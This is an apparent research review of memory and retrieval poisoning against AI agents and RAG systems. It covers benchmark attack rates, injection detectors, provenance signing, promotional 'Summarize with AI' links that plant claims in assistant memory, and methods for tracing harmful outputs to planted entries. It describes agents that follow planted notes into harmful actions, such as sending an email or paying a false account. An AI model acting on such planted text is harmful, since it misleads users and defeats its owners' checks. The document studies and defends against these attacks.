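| False fact | 600 | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| False record of a past task | 600 | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| False step in a skill | 240 | n/a | n/a | 58.33 | 61.67 |
| Average | | 34.25 | 17.40 | 66.67 | 64.70 |

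Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish. For false facts, it is about 27 percent in Hermes and 0.5 percent in OpenClaw. Hermes does worse partly because it saves notes more readily and loads them in every session. (OpenClaw doesn't create skills in this way, so it has no figures for the last attack.)

Both agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the rates could be quite different with another model. For email, chat and web pages, the test also placed the planted text directly beside the user's question, labeled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it.

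Dash and colleagues then tried four detectors on the incoming text. They classify the first three kinds of attack as having explicit signs, mainly commands, and the other three as having none.

| Detector | Attacks caught (%) | With explicit signs (%) | Without (%) | Harmless text flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
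| CommandSans | 52.33 | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |

PromptArmor did best, but it missed more than half of the attacks that had no explicit signs. It used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, as its judge here, so a current model might do better.

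The percentages are imprecise because the samples were probably small. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the detectors ran on about 300 attacks and 300 harmless texts instead of the whole benchmark. PromptArmor's 1 percent false-positive rate would then mean that it wrongly flagged three harmless texts, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 percent. In a store of 200,000 entries, that range is about 400 to 6,000 false alarms.

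CommandSans's 45 percent may partly reflect what it is designed to flag. It marks any instruction to an AI system, malicious or not, and some of the harmless cases contain information that the agent is supposed to save. Some of its false alarms may therefore be correct by its own standard, though they would still take up a reviewer's time.

Retraining on memory attacks had mixed results, though Dash and colleagues conclude that it brings no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural. Overall recall rose only modestly for two detectors and fell for PromptArmor. But after retraining, CommandSans caught more attacks and raised four fifths fewer false alarms. PIGuard's recall on attacks without explicit signs rose from 18 to 47 percent, but its false-positive rate rose sixteenfold.

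These figures apply to stored entries only by analogy, because the detectors scanned emails and web pages before the agent had written anything down. A stored note is shorter and often in the agent's own words, so an order in the original may have become a plain statement about what the user wants, which would be harder to detect. But a false claim buried in a long document may be easier to notice when it stands alone in a note. Memory also holds many legitimate preferences, so scanning it could produce false alarms much more often than in MPBench.

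### False alarms on procedures

A company's store may contain thousands of genuine procedures, and the studies here didn't test detectors on runbooks. The closest evidence comes from other documents that contain or discuss instructions.

PIGuard flagged 24.6 percent of the passages that Liu took from READMEs, the introductory files of software projects. The main cause was markup, such as table codes and links, rather than the installation steps that these files often include. After Liu removed the markup, the rate fell to 5.6 percent. Owners should therefore try stripping markup before a scan, which takes almost no effort.

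Text about attacks is harder to classify correctly. Corll collected 2,386 security documents that quote or discuss injections. A simple classifier caught 96 percent of attacks in the main test but also flagged 51.9 percent of these harmless documents. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 21.3 percent. A security team's wiki could therefore produce a large share of a company's alarms.

Formal obligations seem easier to handle. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) used real regulations, company filings, medical and scientific abstracts, and reports on software failures, in which a model had planted text. A judge that knew the document's field scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of an injection. Legitimate sentences with words such as "shall" or "must" averaged 0.022, almost the same as other legitimate sentences, and none reached the high-risk threshold of 0.6. The planted sentences averaged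 0.406, and only 42 percent of them reached 0.6, so the lack of false alarms is partly due to cautious scoring. The analysis covers 84 of 122 documents. Its results for regulations, which are written for people, may not apply to runbooks, which an agent may be expected to carry out.

Training detectors on harmless examples only partly fixes false positives. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) retrained two detectors with 419 harmless texts containing security-related language. One detector's false-positive rate on specially written examples fell from 48 to 0.1 percent, but most false positives on text from outside sources remained.

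An owner can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on procedures that someone has already checked. If none of 300 procedures triggers an alarm, the true rate for similar procedures is probably below 1 percent.

### From "gives orders" to "planted", and back

How strongly an instruction suggests that someone planted an entry depends on how common instructions are among the store's harmless entries:

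odds after finding an instruction = odds before × (share of planted entries with instructions / share of harmless entries with instructions)

An instruction is stronger evidence of planting in reference material than in agent memory. Suppose half of the harmless notes in a memory log are preferences or rules, which are also instructions. Even if every planted note contains an instruction, finding one in a note only doubles the odds that the note was planted. In an index of 200,000 chunks from product manuals, perhaps one harmless chunk in 10,000 addresses an AI system. If 20 chunks are planted and half of those address an AI, a search will find about 10 planted chunks and 20 harmless ones, and a set of results in which one in three is planted is worth reviewing.

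Some documents, such as runbooks and project files for coding agents, are supposed to contain instructions. For these, checking what has changed since the last approved version is more useful than flagging every instruction.

Even an inserted instruction may be harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that many of the "attacks" in BIPIA are ordinary requests, such as recommending a book or translating a reply. When a detector lets these requests through, its measured recall falls even though it has missed nothing dangerous.

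The absence of orders is also weak evidence that an entry is safe. In MPBench, 1,440 of the 3,240 attacks (44 percent) have no explicit signs. That share reflects the benchmark's design, not how often real attackers choose this approach. But if it held in a store where nearly all harmless entries are plain statements, the odds that an entry was planted would fall by only a little more than half when it contained no orders. Attackers who know that owners scan for orders also have a reason to avoid them.

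Auditors can look for specific details instead. A false policy usually has to name something the attacker controls, such as a web address or bank account, or waive a safeguard, such as a second check on payments. Software can extract these details from a store and compare them with lists of approved addresses, accounts and exceptions. Dash and colleagues recommend a similar check for agents, comparing each new memory with what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which outside addresses it may contact. Such comparisons would catch the false password page however its author worded it, but they would miss a wrong drug dose or tax rate, which an auditor can find only by checking the content against a reliable source.

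## What counts as an untrusted origin

Checks on wording and on retrieval counts can both miss a wrong drug dose. An auditor can still ask where the dose came from, but the name at the top of the page may not identify the source.

### Who could have changed the words

For an audit, the origin of an entry is everyone who could have changed its words before the model read them. The entry deserves only as much trust as the least trusted of those people. Stores usually keep something simpler, such as the folder a file is in, the account that uploaded it or the team that owns the page. Those labels can be correct and still hide the person who matters, as in these invented cases:

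| Entry | Label in the store | Who could have changed the words |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki page on supplier payments | Owned by the finance team | Anyone with edit rights, including the unknown account that edited last |
| Manual chapter with a pasted support ticket | Uploaded by the manual's editor | The customer who wrote the ticket, as well as the editor |
| Agent's note that summarises a web page | Written by the agent | Whoever controls the web page, as well as the agent |

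If the wiki keeps a complete edit history, the auditor can compare the current payments page with the last version from a known editor, and only the words that differ are of unknown origin. Without a history, the auditor has to treat the whole page as the stranger's work, because the stranger could have written any sentence in it.

The finished manual doesn't show that a customer wrote the pasted paragraph. The editor's name gives readers some reason to trust the customer's fix if the editor tested it before publishing, but if the editor only corrected the spelling, the customer is still the only person vouching for it.

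An agent's summary of a web page is harder to trace to its source than copied text, because the wording is new. An auditor who searches the memory log for sentences from a suspicious page won't find them, even though the page's claims are there. Agents choose the content of most of their own notes, so this is common.

### What a provenance record should hold

A provenance record keeps the origin attached to the text. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, designed one for agent memory, and most of its fields would suit a document index or a wiki too:

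| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Entry identifier and time of writing | Match the entry to a retrieval log |
| Writer: a user, an agent, a tool or an outside source | See which person or program stored the entry |
| Fingerprint of the original source | Check whether the source has changed since |
| Fingerprint of the prompt at the time of writing | Confirm what the agent had in front of it |
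| Parents: the entries it draws on, with a weight for each | Trace a summary back to the text behind it |
| Trust level | Sort entries for review |
| Signature | Detect later changes to the entry or its record |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a text, and changing one character produces a different code. It can show that a web page has changed but can't recover the old wording, so the owner also needs to keep a copy of important sources.

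Documents need two more fields, one for how the text arrived (typed, pasted or imported automatically) and one for the name of anyone who checked it. The second would distinguish the editor who tested the customer's fix from the one who only pasted it.

### Chunking, summarising and merging

A record of a document's origin is useful only if it survives processing. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) gives an early example of what happens without such a record. Ask Astro was an open-source support chatbot whose index combined official software documentation with public discussions from GitHub and Stack Overflow. It skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower, but otherwise treated public comments as being as authoritative as the official documentation. If someone deleted a forum post, the copy stayed in the index, where the forum's moderators couldn't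 see it.

Ask Astro also saved each GitHub discussion as one string of text, with the authors' names inside it. A commenter could imitate the layout to make invented statements appear to come from the software's makers, a flaw the developers fixed. Software should keep the author in a separate field that no contributor can write to, and copy the whole provenance record to every chunk. It should also start a new chunk wherever the author changes within a document. Trail of Bits recommended passing on deletions promptly and recording moderators' decisions in the provenance records.

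Summaries and merged entries have several sources, so they need a rule for combining trust levels. Ouyang and Hou use four levels: 0 for trusted text such as the user's own words, 1 and 2 for text that a model derived from trusted or untrusted material, and 3 for outside text. A new entry takes the level of its riskiest important parent:

level(c) = the highest level(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

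Here c is the new entry, w(p, c) is a weight from 0 to 1 for how much parent p influenced c, and τ is a threshold. Suppose an agent writes a note from a user's message (level 0, weight 0.8) and a web page (level 3, weight 0.4), with τ at 0.3. Both parents count, so the note gets level 3. If the web page's weight were 0.2, the page would not count and the note would get level 0, although some of its content might still come from the web.

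The simplest weighting gives a 1 to everything the agent had retrieved when it wrote the note. This misses few sources, but it spreads the outside label quickly. Suppose one memory in ten comes from outside and each new note draws on five older ones at random. About 41 percent of the new notes inherit the label. If each note in the next round draws on five of these new notes, the share rises to 93 percent, and the label no longer helps an auditor decide what to read first. Alternatively, a second model can score each source's influence, but the sources may contain text written to sway that model.

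Ouyang and Hou limit the damage from over-labelling by applying the label only when an agent attempts something sensitive, and then to each detail separately. For example, an agent may read an outside note while preparing a payment, but the recipient's account has to come from a trusted bill. In their test of 13 legitimate actions that involved both trusted and outside text, blocking any action with outside text present stopped all 13. Checking each detail let 9 go ahead, some after the software had replaced an attacker's value with one from a trusted source, and no attacker's value got through. Auditors can likewise start with outside-derived notes that contain an account number, a web address or a dose.

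Exact duplicates can be an exception to the riskiest-parent rule. If a forum post repeats a paragraph of the official manual word for word, a merged entry can keep the manual's label, because the manual's author wrote those words. This exception doesn't cover near-duplicates, because an attacker may have planted the difference, even if it is only one digit.

### What a signature proves

Anyone who can edit a store may also be able to edit its provenance records, so MemLineage signs them. A digital signature lets software check that the holder of a particular secret key signed an entry and that nobody has changed it since. Each user, agent and registered tool has its own key. The software also adds each signed entry's fingerprint to a log that it only extends, so a deletion leaves a marker. Speed is not an obstacle, since writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and verifying one took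 0.08.

Ouyang and Hou compared signatures alone with signatures plus the list of parents, in three scripted attacks:

| Defence | Outsider stores an entry without a registered key | Planted entry gets in under the agent's own key | Agent summarises misleading outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and parents | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

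Signatures fail in the last two columns because an authorised writer stored the entry after being misled, so the signature is valid. In a longer test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and read only the summary in the next. With signatures alone, the summary had a valid signature, a "trusted" label and no recorded source, and the agent sent an email it should not have sent. When the record kept the link to the vendor's document, the software blocked the email.

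These scripts illustrate the design but don't measure how often it would succeed in practice. Ouyang and Hou also ran the two-session test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The model took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16 percent.

The protection also depends on a complete list of parents. If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the entry trusted by default. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, an agent stored a note without declaring its outside source, and the harmful action went ahead. In another, the scoring model's confidence fell with each successive summary, giving weights of 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the summaries kept the outside label through the fourth and lost it at the fifth.

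A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on a note with no recorded parent. This closes the first gap, but it also blocks reminders that the user dictated directly, which have no parent either. An auditor doesn't have to block anything and can treat a missing source as unknown.

Changes to an entry's retrieval weight also matter, because they could increase its influence without altering its text. *MutMem* (2026) focuses on signing these changes and calls signatures and lineage tracking prior art.

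### Recommendations saved in the user's name

Even an accurate record of who saved an entry can be misleading about who composed it. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to write promotional claims into an assistant's memory. The links were typically behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled request for a summary that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source.

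All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive ones inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let website owners easily add such buttons.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants saved the claims. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. The findings show that ordinary companies try this, but not how many users' memories they have changed.

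The company's text reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so a record that names the user as the writer misidentifies the author, even though the account is correct. Ouyang and Hou class user prompts as trusted, so a memory saved this way would probably start at level 0. To prevent that, the record's route field has to distinguish text the user typed from text a link filled in.

Microsoft warns that the damage can spread beyond the company's own claims. Many of these sites also have comments or forums, and an assistant that treats the site as trusted may give a stranger's comment the same weight as the company's own content. This repeats the error of judging a wiki page by its owner.

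Most assistants let users view their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Microsoft also advises security teams to search email and chat messages for links that open an assistant with pre-filled text containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Teams can then use click records to find who opened those links and check their memories first.

### Auditing a wiki one edit at a time

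If the finance team wrote a 2,000-word page and a stranger changed six digits, a label for the whole page will still list the finance team as its origin, because they wrote almost all of it. Auditors should therefore examine what each edit changed, who made it, and whether anyone has checked it.

Wikipedia has long experience with untrusted contributions because anyone can edit most of its pages. Its English edition received about 4.5 million non-bot edits a month in 2025, according to *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the tracker Wikimedia's developers use to plan their work. Volunteers patrol a list of recent changes, compare the text before and after each edit, and revert (undo) bad ones. On small wikis, much of this work falls to global volunteers who watch dozens or hundreds of wikis, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

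Until someone reverts a bad edit, readers see it and connectors can copy it into an index. Wikimedia Phabricator's *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?* proposes to measure the median time until another user reverts vandalism. Its working definition of vandalism is an article edit by an account with fewer than 15 edits and less than 48 hours of activity that a different editor reverts within 12 hours. This definition makes vandalism easy to count, but it excludes false statements that stay up longer than 12 hours and all edits from established accounts.

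Reviewing edits before publication closes this window. German Wikipedia normally shows visitors the latest version approved by an experienced editor, so newcomers' edits wait for review. English Wikipedia does the same for selected pages, in a system called "pending changes". Reviewers mainly look for obvious vandalism, so a plausible wrong number can still pass.

Wikimedia also has models that score each edit's risk of being reverted. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, developers used edits from August 2024 onwards to set a separate threshold for each wiki, so that a list for patrollers would include about 15 percent of unreverted edits. The recall and precision figures in the table count reverted edits as bad.

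| Wikipedia edition | Edits | Later reverted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 210,459 | 12,582 | 92% | 28% |
| German | 3,381,092 | 135,169 | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 2,072,019 | 55,274 | 56% | 9% |
| Malay | 116,344 | 8,896 | 30% | 14% |
| Urdu | 808,440 | 1,526 | 80% | 1% |

On the German wiki, the model flagged 108,265 reverted edits and 486,875 that stayed. Recall was the same on the Urdu wiki, but 99 in 100 flagged edits there were false alarms because editors reverted so few edits. The threshold needed to reach 15 percent ranged from 0.26 for Urdu to 0.94 for Malay.

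A revert is only a rough sign of a bad edit. Editors also undo well-meant changes, and a false statement that nobody noticed is counted in these figures as a good edit. A planted falsehood is more likely to go unnoticed than a page full of insults, so the recall figures are probably too high for planted text.

Automoderator, a Wikimedia tool, goes further and automatically reverts edits whose score exceeds a threshold that each community sets. Developers estimated its effect on the Simple English Wikipedia in the last week of January 2026. They used a threshold, based on the Indonesian edition, that they expected to produce about 1 percent errors. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of 4,508 edits, while bots and people had reverted only 509. At least 70 of its reverts, or 12 percent, would therefore have removed edits that the community kept.

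The wiki's existing bot was much more cautious and made about 32 reverts that week. Editors overturned two of them, or 6.2 percent. On the Romanian edition, editors there overturned 1.7 percent of a similar bot's reverts. Both percentages exclude errors that nobody corrected.

Wikipedia's practice of reviewing edits suits a company wiki better than its automatic scores do. The scores estimate whether Wikipedia's volunteers would revert an edit, and a changed account number looks much like a routine update. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate the impact of temporary accounts on automoderator* mentions that one of the scoring models has a known bias against unregistered editors. A company that scored edits similarly might keep flagging new employees and overlook a long-serving employee's stolen account. Automoderator also skips newly created pages, according to Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, a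 listing of the tool's source code. An outsider may well plant a document as a new page, so a company has to check new pages separately.

A company also has some advantages over Wikipedia. Its editors usually have named accounts, and far fewer of its pages would do serious harm if they were wrong. The owner can list those pages, require a second person to approve each edit to them, and set the connector to index only approved versions. If someone changes an account number on one of these pages, the model keeps receiving the old number until someone in finance confirms the new one. For the remaining pages, checking recent changes is probably enough, as long as reverting an edit also updates the index.

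### Admitting only trusted sources

An owner could avoid much of this work by refusing every document from a source that nobody vouches for. Pathak and Sharma compared their admission check with this policy. The policy stopped every planted hub, but they point out that it can keep false positives to 1 percent only if the owner already trusts at least 99 percent of harmless sources.

The 99 percent follows from the definition and needs no experiment. The policy rejects every harmless document from an unvetted source, so

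false-positive rate = 1 − share of harmless documents that come from trusted sources

If the owner of a store of 200,000 entries trusts the sources of 90 percent of them, a policy of removing the rest discards about 20,000 entries, nearly all of them harmless. Leong found the same problem with outgoing email, where a rule that flagged every message to an outside recipient flagged all 129 legitimate messages.

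The perfect recall is also less impressive because every planted hub in the comparison came from an untrusted source. The policy would admit an edit from a colleague's stolen account, and it could admit the pasted support ticket and the agent's summary because their labels are misleading.

The 99 percent requirement is a decisive objection to the strict policy for a support forum or an agent that reads the web. It matters much less for a small set of entries on drug doses or supplier accounts, because a few known departments write all the genuine entries and a wrongly rejected one only has to wait for approval. An owner can therefore apply the strict policy to those subjects and leave the rest of the store open.

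Elsewhere, origin works better as a second test. The admission check flagged 1.2 percent of random harmless documents, or about 2,400 in a store of 200,000. If 90 percent of those come from trusted sources and reviewers skip them, about 240 false alarms remain. The saving could be especially large for natural hubs, most of which the check flags at its strict setting. Pathak and Sharma suggest combining the two tests but have not tried it. However, anyone could avoid review by getting text into a trusted source, even if the check flagged that text. Where many people can edit a source, the owner should therefore decide whether to trust each edit rather than the source as a whole.

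## Finding which stored entry caused a harmful output

Suppose the false bank details get past every check, and the finance department discovers that it sent a £20,000 invoice payment to a stranger. The retrieval log shows that the assistant had five entries in its prompt when it gave the account number. The error may have come from one entry, several together, or none of them, since models also make mistakes on their own. If the owner deletes the wrong entry, the store will lose a good entry and the error will recur.

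### Why reading the log is not enough

A retrieved entry is responsible for an output only if the output would have been different without it. An auditor can try to judge this from the log. Xu and colleagues had a model judge which memories had harmed a coding agent. To blame a memory, the model had to quote the instruction or claim in it, identify the action that followed, and cite the harmful consequence. Typos by the agent, missing tools and unrelated failures did not count against a memory.

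Even with such rules, a log often fits several explanations. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) examined 64 failures caused by a planted memory. The memory read like legitimate policy and no detector raised an alert, so one log-based method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another method gave an ambiguous result every time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that operators misled this way may retrain the model instead of quarantining the memory.

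*From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) derives a limit on what any reader of a log can achieve. For two equally likely culprits,

chance of blaming the wrong one ≥ (1 − TV) / 2

TV is again the total variation distance, here between the logs that the two candidate entries would produce. If it is 0.1, even the best reader of the logs will be wrong at least 45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

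This limit applies only to passive observation. An auditor can also rerun the event without one entry and see whether the harm disappears, which is called counterfactual replay. Rerunning the event several times with and without the entry measures the effect in the leverage formula for that single event. If the assistant gives the false account number in nine of ten runs with the entry and one of ten without it, the effect is about 0.8.

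Asking the model which entries it used takes less computation but is less reliable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) on texts planted with PoisonedRAG's method, and the model missed 17 to 33 percent of them. *AttnTrace* (2025) adds that instructions in a planted text can make the model cite the wrong source.

### How MemAudit ranks memories

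Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine replay with a search for contradictions. Their software starts from harmful events that somebody has already noticed. Each event consists of a question, the harmful output and the memories that the agent retrieved. For each retrieved memory m, the software replays the event without m and calculates

influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output without m)

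Here h is a harm score, 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other, so the influence is 1 if the harm disappears and 0 if it persists. When there are several events, the software adds up the results.

It then compares every memory in the store with its neighbours, meaning memories on similar subjects. A small language model estimates how strongly each pair contradicts each other, and the software calculates

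anomaly(m) = sum over neighbours n of w(m, n) × similarity(m, n)

where w(m, n) is the strength of the contradiction. This rests on the assumption that genuine memories mostly agree with their neighbours and planted ones often don't.

Finally, the software puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

suspicion(m) = 0.6 × influence(m) + 0.4 × anomaly(m)

It removes the top-ranked memories all at once, after analysing every event, so that an early deletion can't affect later replays.

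### Two copies that hide each other

Replaying a query with one entry removed at a time can identify a single harmful entry, but it fails when the store holds a second copy of that entry. Suppose a store holds two genuine notes of a supplier's account number and one planted note with a false number, and that conflicting notes contradict each other fully (w = 1) and have a similarity of 0.9. Removing the planted note stops the error, so its influence is 1. The planted note also contradicts both genuine notes, so its anomaly score is 1.8, while each genuine note contradicts only the planted one and scores 0.9.

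Suppose a store holds two planted copies and one genuine note. When the auditor removes the first copy, the assistant still reads the false number in the second, so the first copy's influence is 1 − 1 = 0. The second copy scores zero for the same reason. The last column of the table shows each score divided by the highest score of its kind in that store, unless all are zero.

| Store | Entry | Influence | Anomaly | Suspicion |
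|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted, two genuine | Planted note | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| One planted, two genuine | Each genuine note | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Two planted, one genuine | Each planted copy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Two planted, one genuine | Genuine note | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

In the second store, the genuine note ranks first for removal because it now disagrees with the majority. The auditor has to remove the copies in any redundant group together, which here means all notes that give the same account number. Their joint influence is then 1.

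### What MemAudit achieved

Tan and colleagues tested the software against MINJA, an attack in which someone plants memories simply by using the agent. In one task, the agent answered multiple-choice questions and the planted memories made it give wrong answer labels. In the other, it shopped online and the planted memories steered it to a particular product. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4o, before and after each method deleted the same number of memories:

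| Task | Share of memories planted | Before | Random deletion | Most-retrieved deleted | Most contradictory deleted | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20% | 70% | 74% | 67% | 58% | 0% |
| Shopping | 15% | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 0% |

Deleting the most-retrieved memories barely helped with the questions and left most attacks working in the shopping task. Retrieval frequency is therefore a poor way to identify which memory caused a known failure, although counting retrievals can reveal planted entries that many queries retrieve.

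The rate after MemAudit was also zero with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek it was zero for shopping and 10 percent for the questions, although another table in the paper gives 0 percent for what appears to be the same setting. Both parts of the score contributed. With GPT-4o, 32 percent of attacks on the questions still worked when the score used only replay, and 46 percent when it used only contradictions.

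Besides 0.6, Tan and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which left between 19 and 43 percent of attacks working, depending on the model and task. For GPT-4o on the questions, the rate was 34 percent at a weight of 0.4, zero at 0.6 and 29 percent at 0.8. They don't mention using separate data to choose the weight. If they chose it on the tests they report, the zero rates at 0.6 are too optimistic, and an owner with a different store can't assume 0.6 is right for it.

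The method also fails abruptly as planted memories become more common. When they made up 25 percent of the store, 40 to 70 percent of attacks on the questions still worked after the audit. In the shopping task, 80 to 87 percent still worked when planted memories made up 24 percent of the store. Tan and colleagues explain that the planted memories then support one another, as the two copies do in the example. They suggest restoring an earlier version of the store in such cases.

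Few attackers could plant a quarter of a large store, but a smaller share may be enough. The planted share of entries on the targeted subject probably matters more than the share of the whole store, because replay covers only the retrieved entries and the anomaly score covers only neighbours. PoisonedRAG's five texts per question made up less than 0.0002 percent of its main store, yet they could fill all five retrieval places. MemAudit might also fail against that attack, though Tan and colleagues tested it only against MINJA.

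The benchmarks were also small, with about 10 questions and 30 shopping tasks, repeated ten times, judging by the reported percentages. All three models date from 2024, and a current model might follow fewer planted memories. The success rates cover only the tasks under attack, so they don't show whether the deletions made the agent worse at other tasks.

In the tests, the harm score checked for the exact answer labels or product that the attack was aiming for. A real auditor would not have that information and would have to write a check from a complaint, such as "gives an account number that is not on the finance department's list". Somebody also has to notice the harm before MemAudit can start, and the company might lose several payments to the false bank details before anyone does.

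### DriftGuard: estimating influence before the agent acts

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs replays in advance instead of waiting for a complaint, and trains a model to predict the results.

To create the training data, the software saves the agent's state just before an action. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites one of the four retrieved memories, taking out anything that looks like a harmful directive and keeping the facts. The agent then continues from the saved state twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one, and the software records whether the rewriting

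- changed the agent's next action,
- stopped an attack that had succeeded,
- prevented a breach of the task's rules, or
- turned a failed task into a successful one.

It repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result for each question. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns to predict the four results from the task, the history so far and the memories, all of which are known before the action. Removing the history lowered a standard score that combines precision and recall from 0.61 to 0.47 on one benchmark, which suggests that the same memory can be harmless at one step and dangerous at another.

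The small model predicts four probabilities for each retrieved memory, and the highest is the memory's risk score. If the score reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent reads it.

Pan and colleagues measured how well the small model identifies memories that have at least one of the four effects. The table gives the results for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna at a false-positive rate of 10 percent. The precision column is calculated from the other figures.

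| Benchmark | Memories with an effect | Recall, DriftGuard | Precision, DriftGuard | Recall, Claude Opus 5 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 31% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 46% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 19% | 40% |

DriftGuard did better than a much larger model given only a few worked examples. But on MPBench it still missed almost half of the memories that had an effect, and four out of five memories it flagged had none. DriftGuard is therefore too inaccurate to justify deleting anything automatically.

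DriftGuard did much better as a defence, partly because rewriting a harmless memory does little damage. Pan and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on each of three other benchmarks. Without a defence, 20 to 77 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3 to 6 percent with DriftGuard. The agents also completed more of their tasks with DriftGuard in all nine combinations. It rewrote any memory whose predicted risk was above a threshold of about 3 to 9 percent. When Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold almost to zero, DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory and task success collapsed.

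DriftGuard added only 1.5 seconds and 986 tokens per task, and rewriting took about 80 percent of that time. Replaying the event for every memory during use would have been roughly 20 times slower. Most of the work comes earlier, in labelling the training memories. The training sets for the three defence benchmarks contained about 6,800 to 9,300 labelled memories each, and three comparisons per memory means at least 20,000 replays for each benchmark. An owner whose agent does different work might have to repeat much of this, since Pan and colleagues don't guarantee that the method stays safe in new domains or against new attacks.

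DriftGuard's training labels have the same weakness as MemAudit's influence score because the software rewrites only one memory at a time. If two copies support the same harmful action, neither gets a positive label. The trained model may still recognise copies from cases in which a similar memory acted alone. In one example, three of the four retrieved memories carried a false transaction number, and DriftGuard gave them risk scores of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.20, all above the threshold of 0.033. One of the three attacks also used three planted memories per task, and its success rate fell to between 5 and 6 percent. These results are encouraging, but before permanently deleting a flagged memory, an auditor should use replay to confirm its effect, along with that of any other entries that make the same claim.

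### Tracing a wrong answer to planted documents

A question-answering system usually retrieves once and answers, while an agent may take dozens of steps after reading a memory, so replay takes much less compute for RAG. Researchers have built several RAG tracing methods that start from a reported wrong answer.

RAGForensics, proposed by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, uses a language model as a judge. It retrieves the top five texts for the question, asks the judge whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, and sets aside those that do. It repeats this until it has found five harmless texts. In their main tests with GPT-4o-mini, it missed at most 3.2 percent of planted texts, and at most 4.7 percent when the attacker knew the method and tried to evade it. It can't trace attacks that cause random errors, because there is no particular wrong answer to look for.

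A later method from the same group, RAGOrigin, has the strongest published results. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested it on five large collections against nine attacks. RAGOrigin first decides how much of the store to examine. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question, gives them to the model in that order in separate groups of five, and checks whether the model produces the wrong answer from each group. It stops when half of the groups tested so far have not produced that answer. If only the first group does, it stops after ten texts.

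Planted texts in sixth or seventh place move up when the owner deletes the ones above them, so it is important to check beyond the top five. When Zhang and colleagues examined only the top five, the method missed 35 to 80 percent of planted texts for six of the nine attacks.

A small model then helps to score each text in three ways:

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

Similarity is how close the embeddings are. Relevance is how easily the small model can predict the question after reading the text, and influence is how easily it can predict the wrong answer. The software standardises the three scores before averaging them, so that none dominates. It then splits the texts into two clusters by their averages and labels those in the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

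RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1 percent of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of the harmless texts it examined. After the owner removed the flagged texts, at most 1 percent of the attacks still worked. RAGForensics did almost as well against attacks meant to produce a false answer, but on two of the collections it missed 54 to 87 percent of texts meant to make the system refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in those texts that misled the judge. Such instructions have less influence on RAGOrigin because it uses the small model's probabilities instead of asking it for a verdict.

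ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general methods for measuring how much each text contributed to an answer, did far worse, missing 24 to 52 percent of planted texts. One reason may be that each attack planted five texts per question, and any one of them might have been enough to produce the answer.

RAGOrigin always splits the texts into two clusters and labels the higher-scoring one as planted, even if the model made the mistake unaided. RAGForensics offers a simple check that would work for either method, which is to remove the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the wrong answer stays the same, the texts probably did not cause it, and the owner should put them back. The higher-scoring cluster can also include outdated pages that nobody planted.

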